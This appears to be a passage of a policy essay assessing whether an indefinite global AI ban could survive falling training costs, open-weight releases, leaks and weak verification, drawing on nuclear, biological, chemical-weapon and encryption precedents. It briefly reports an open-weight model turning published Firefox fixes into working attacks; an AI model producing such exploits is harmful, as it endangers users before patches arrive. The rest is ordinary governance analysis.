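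Such copies are in wide use. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Open-weight models can also be used in ways their developers might regret. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card have matched the best models of the day within a year or less.

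The methods behind earlier models are public too, including the transformer and the basic way to train a model to reason. A few groups publish their training data and code as well as their models' weights. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) calls such models, including OLMo, open-source to distinguish them from open-weight models.

Most open-weight developers still withhold some information. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on users' feedback. A rival that learned this method from a paper might still have too few users to apply it.

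### Falling needs for computing power

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scored higher on Epoch's index and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a sixth as many.

Ho and colleagues (2025) measured this trend in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting many tests on a single scale. They separated the improvement in leading models that came from extra computing power from the improvement that came from better software. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year, twice as fast as the older estimate Scher and colleagues used for their draft ban.

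Followers may gain even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that used the least computing power to reach each level of performance, and estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This probably overstates the gains from new methods, because the most efficient models may owe part of their scores to distillation or to practice on the tests, but followers can use those shortcuts too.

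| Yearly fall in operations needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 3 times (older estimate) | 4.2 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 years |
| 16 times (MIRI, low) | 1.7 years |
| 60 times (MIRI, high) | 1.1 years |

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. The count includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there cautioned that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more. At the sixfold yearly rate, a model that takes 10²⁶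 operations to train today would take 10²⁴ by the middle of 2029.

Much of this progress doesn't depend on secrets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these public advances made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, nearly doubling efficiency each year. The gap between that and sixfold could come from companies' secrets, the small size of the test models, or later stages of training that Patel and Han didn't study.

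Computing power is still scarce. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods as well as to use them. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of this link (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025), a shortage of chips would also slow algorithmic progress. If they are right, the sixfold rate may not continue once the supply of chips stops growing.

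Some methods also bring large gains only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small team that tested a leaked method on the chips it could afford might conclude that it hardly worked.

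## Whether the record counts against an indefinite AI ban

Rivals now match most AI advances within months, and few technical secrets have lasted more than thirty years once capable people wanted them. A critic of an indefinite AI ban could turn this record into an argument:

1. An indefinite ban works only if dangerous AI knowledge stays away from every capable actor for decades or centuries.
2. No secrecy regime with many holders and capable, motivated rivals has kept a technical secret that long.
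3. Knowledge of AI is no easier to keep secret than the knowledge in those cases.
4. Therefore an indefinite ban on AI would fail.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but the first is open to doubt because a ban fails only when somebody builds the AI it prohibits.

### Nuclear restraint without secrecy

The small number of nuclear-armed states is the best evidence that a ban can survive without secrecy. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, even though Kemp found that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge unaided, and competent physicists could design a crude bomb from published papers by the 1960s.

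The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, doesn't depend on keeping knowledge of bombs secret. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review of past attempts to limit science, describes the bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency then tries to track all the material that bombs need, so even a government that knows a great deal about bombs can have trouble enriching uranium unnoticed.

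However, an AI ban would have to work better than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. The treaty let five states keep their weapons. India never joined and exploded a nuclear device in 1974, four years after the treaty took effect. Pakistan and North Korea later tested their own. The treaty can still count as a success, because nine nuclear powers are much less dangerous than fifty, but an AI ban would fail if anyone built even one superintelligence.

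### What the proposed bans would keep secret

Most plans for a ban start with chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a critical size by controlling who gets the hardware or how it operates. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also treats computing power as the main place to intervene, but adds that governments may have to restrict better algorithms too.

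*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, also relies on monitoring chips. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and to audit each other's data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the Americans could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places they could audit, and the Chinese would have similar assurance about American chips. None of these controls requires anyone to hide how AI works.

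The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts knowledge more than these plans do. Some of its provisions would work better than others after a leak.

| Provision in the draft | If a better training method leaked |
|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Still works until the method makes smaller runs dangerous |
| Monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips | Still works until 16 chips are enough |
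| Only approved techniques in runs above 10²² operations | Still works, because inspectors would check the code and reject the method |
| No funding, teaching or publishing of prohibited research | Has already failed |
| Secure reporting of accidental discoveries | Has already failed |

The last provision is the closest to ordinary classification. Scher and colleagues cite the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons as a precedent, but Howard Morland's reconstruction of the hydrogen bomb is a reason to doubt that such a rule would keep methods secret. However, their draft aims mainly to prevent discoveries. Nobody can leak or steal a method that nobody has found, so for new methods the main remaining danger is that someone invents one despite the ban.

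Article VIII of the draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a ban, restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and anything that makes leading models more efficient to develop or use. The November 2025 draft is narrower, covering only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or undermine verification. A narrow rule is easier to obey, but it leaves more people free to discover something dangerous by accident.

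How often they would do so depends on how many keep working. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into leading AI research to 1–10% of its former level. The computing power needed for a given ability now falls about sixfold a year. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, that rate would drop to about 1.2-fold a year at 10% of the effort.

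| Yearly fall before the ban | Time for a hundredfold fall without a ban | At 10% of the effort | At 1% of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 42 years | 420 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 26 years | 260 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 11 years | 110 years |

A hundredfold fall would let sixteen unmonitored chips do in a week what takes 10²⁴ operations today, the most the draft allows. (A patient owner could reach 10²⁴ operations anyway, in about two years.)

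The slowdown could be smaller than the table suggests. People who keep working in secret may be unusually able, and they would probably try the most promising ideas first. They also wouldn't need many chips to start. About half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) therefore concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the development of new methods dramatically. But a secret group with few chips would struggle to find out which of its ideas work in large training runs.

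*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A ban could last a few years with little secrecy, as long as inspectors controlled the chips. To last a century, it would have to prevent or contain nearly every important discovery, so the longer a ban is meant to last, the more it depends on controlling knowledge.

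### Violators have secrets to keep

A ban also shifts the need for secrecy to anyone building prohibited AI, who has to hide the project, the staff and the chips. The long record of leaks is therefore partly encouraging for inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines 28 ways to check compliance and predicts that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering will work best against hidden projects. It suggests paying informants, as the American financial regulator does through a programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

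Leaks alone might not expose a project in time. If 1,000 people worked on a secret project for three years, the chance that at least one of them exposed it would be about 1% at Grimes's lowest leak rate and 48% at his highest. Rewards and offers of asylum should raise the rate, but nobody knows by how much.

The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, shows how large a hidden violation can be. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then continued its programme for two decades with tens of thousands of workers at dozens of facilities. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Western governments had suspected it well before then, but the treaty provided no inspectors who could find out whether they were right.

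The AI draft allows up to twenty inspections a year of suspicious sites in each country. But an executive council must approve each one unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and the other would then have to rely on its spies.

### Rivals acting together

The premise about past secrecy regimes is well supported. Greek fire may be an exception, but few people knew how to make it and the evidence is thin. It is less clear whether those regimes resemble a ban. Most protected a secret from a rival that wanted to use it, and they aimed only to delay the rival. Klaus Fuchs could give his secrets to a government eager to build a bomb. If the United States and China both prohibited a method of training AI, the two richest potential buyers would instead be trying to catch anyone who sold it.

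Governments have hardly ever tried to jointly suppress a technology in this way, and the nearest attempts had mixed results. In 1974 American biologists called for a voluntary pause in some genetic engineering while scientists agreed on safety rules, but Soviet scientists carried on. In 2012 influenza researchers planned to stop certain dangerous experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Both pauses gave time to write rules, and neither was meant to be permanent.

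The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to an AI ban. It has 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, and it provides for inspections and bans research aimed at making chemical weapons. Syria still used such weapons after joining in 2013. Members can demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that none has ever done so. The great powers also gave up much less by renouncing chemical weapons than they would by renouncing advanced AI.

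Abecassis, who helped write the draft agreement, points to former enemies that formed defensive coalitions against an urgent common threat. Members of such coalitions still compete with each other, however. The alliance against Germany gave Soviet intelligence much of its access to the Manhattan Project. An AI agreement would similarly let American and Chinese inspectors read the other country's training code, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

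Joint suppression also requires governments to agree on the danger, and so far they mostly treat AI as a contest. In an essay on how American and Chinese AI might compare in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

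The Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, wants the US government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI. That would be a first step towards joint suppression. No two great powers have yet kept each other from a technology that both badly wanted, so the record doesn't show how long such an arrangement would last.

### Whether AI is easier to hide

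*Restricting Dangerous Research* gives three reasons why nuclear secrecy was feasible in the early Cold War. A rival without a stolen design needed years of experiments. Officials could recognise dangerous information, such as the critical mass of uranium. And a bomb needed mines, reactors and other facilities that were hard to conceal. According to the review, secrecy is less feasible for AI in all three respects, because researchers carry methods from one company to another, the same method can be harmless or dangerous, and anyone can rent chips.

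It is probably right about the methods but too pessimistic about the facilities. Renting a few chips is easy, but training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their size, power use and other traces. Finding them gets harder as better methods reduce the number of chips needed, and it no longer helps once somebody has trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* points out that a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. The weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. No government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

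For ideas that need little equipment, American controls on encryption are a closer precedent than the atomic bomb. The United States classed cryptography as a munition in 1954, so exporting it without permission was a crime. By the 1990s banks and internet companies needed strong encryption. Opponents of the controls printed encryption methods in books and on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann put a free encryption program on the internet. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that the US Constitution protected source code as speech, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of its restrictions on ordinary commercial software. An American law against publishing AI methods would probably be challenged on the same free-speech grounds, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether such a law is constitutional.

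The skill needed for large training runs might be easier to suppress. People can lose a skill they stop practising, as the trouble with Fogbank showed. But the draft would allow runs of up to 10²⁴ operations, which would keep some of this skill alive, and researchers have already published many of the basic methods.

AI may also speed up reinvention. A government that bans a line of research can interview a few thousand scientists, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that AI systems doing the research would be easy to copy and much harder to detect. Monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, and inspectors could filter what it did on chips they controlled, but they couldn't filter an open-weight model running on hidden chips. Overall, AI methods look harder to keep secret than nuclear designs were, while large training runs are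 still about as hard to hide as a uranium plant.

### Schell and Schelling on living with the knowledge

Nobody can make people forget what is already public, so a ban has to work while people still have that knowledge. Advocates of nuclear disarmament faced the same problem. The American writer Jonathan Schell believed that knowledge of the bomb was permanent, according to The New Republic, but in 1984 he proposed that the superpowers abolish nuclear weapons. The New York Review of Books quotes him as relying on each nation's knowledge that a breakdown of the agreement "would be to no one's ...". He didn't want a world police force to enforce it.

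Schell thought the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could keep the peace. A country that secretly built ten bombs would gain little if its enemy could soon build ten as well. Deterrence would continue without any weapons because countries would still know how to build them. *The Seventh Decade*, Resurgence's review of a later book by Schell, calls this knowledge the "bomb in the mind".

Schell also argued in *The Power of Abolition* that great powers that had given up their own nuclear weapons would unite against anyone who tried to acquire them. He could not imagine Russia and China letting Iran build a bomb if they were planning to disarm themselves. He accepted that the capacity to make nuclear weapons "can never be entirely erased", and that if Russia itself broke the agreement, the others could only rearm.

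The economist Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, thought abolishing nuclear weapons would make the world more dangerous. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he argued that "having the bomb" really means being able to produce a certain number of weapons by a certain date. He compared this to Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one within a day of deciding to. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, so a responsible government would hide some and assume others had too.

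Schelling expected these governments to race to rearm in a crisis. Whoever got the first few bombs could destroy the other side's laboratories or use the threat of bombing to demand its surrender. Fear of being second would push each side to strike early. He pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, yet governments invented and used them before the war ended. "It would be a nervous world," he concluded, and he preferred the quiet that existing arsenals had produced.

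Schell and Schelling both assumed that the knowledge of how to build the weapons would survive, but they disagreed about how much a small head start would be worth. Schell is right that cheating gains little if the slower side can still build enough weapons to retaliate. But if the faster side can use its first few weapons to stop the other from building any, Schelling is right.

For AI, the temptation to cheat on a ban depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If it would kill everyone, including its makers, a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. If it would obey its makers, even a short lead could bring enormous power, and the temptation would be stronger than in Schelling's world. Governments that disagree about whether it could be controlled would also disagree about how much they could trust each other.

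The draft agreement leaves little time to react if a government openly breaks it. AI chips would keep running existing models under supervision, so a government that expelled the inspectors would already have the hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept the greater risk of keeping the chips so that people can continue to use today's AI. Supporters of a ban can't adopt Schelling's alternative, in which several rivals keep a few weapons each, because they want to prevent even a few superintelligences.

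### What 5, 20 or 50 years would be worth

Even if the argument from history is correct, it doesn't establish when a ban would fail. If the hazard of failure were 5% a year, a ban would have a 78% chance of lasting five years, 37% of lasting twenty and 8% of lasting fifty. It would almost certainly fail within a century, but its supporters might have gained what they wanted by then.

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The pause could be used to make a longer ban workable. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that securely report how they are being used. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise describes a short pause as time to prepare a long moratorium, during which people could still use narrow AI for problems such as disease.

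Other supporters want longer. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *Plan A*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Rodriguez and Cox say this time would go towards making AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping mistakes reversible, while the economy kept growing very fast. *A Narrow Path*, another plan to prevent human extinction by AI, aims for at least 20 years.

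The value of a delay rises unevenly with its length. If making superintelligence safe takes 15 years of work, a five-year delay may achieve little and a 20-year delay may achieve almost everything. Extending the delay to 50 years would matter mainly if the problem is much harder, or if people also need time to settle who should control the technology. A 50-year delay would also outlast the careers of most people who now know how to train a leading model.

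Critics can reply that people would also die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might have saved some of them. The table below compares those deaths with the roughly 8 billion that extinction would cause, and shows how many percentage points a delay would have to cut from the risk of extinction to save as many lives, on average, as it loses.

| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Reduction needed if AI would prevent all of them | If AI would prevent a tenth |
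|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 300 million | 4 points | 0.4 points |
| 20 years | 1.2 billion | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| 50 years | 3 billion | 37 points | 3.7 points |

According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%. At that level of risk, someone who expects superintelligence to end death at once should reject a 20-year delay even if it removed the whole risk. Someone who expects it to prevent a tenth of deaths should accept a 50-year delay if that removed two-fifths of the risk. Counting future generations makes long delays much more attractive, because extinction would prevent those people from living.

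The table leaves out some costs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's lead, hurt industry and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They answer that the present course is worse because it might put superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. But the danger of abuse probably grows with time, since a 50-year ban would mean watching researchers for their whole careers.

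The value of a ban also depends on how it ends. The draft would let factories keep making existing types of AI chip, so after 20 years the world would probably have far more of them than today. If the agreement then collapsed before anyone had learned to make superintelligence safe, governments could start a faster race than the one they had stopped. If one government had cheated throughout, the ban would have given it a 20-year head start over everyone who obeyed.
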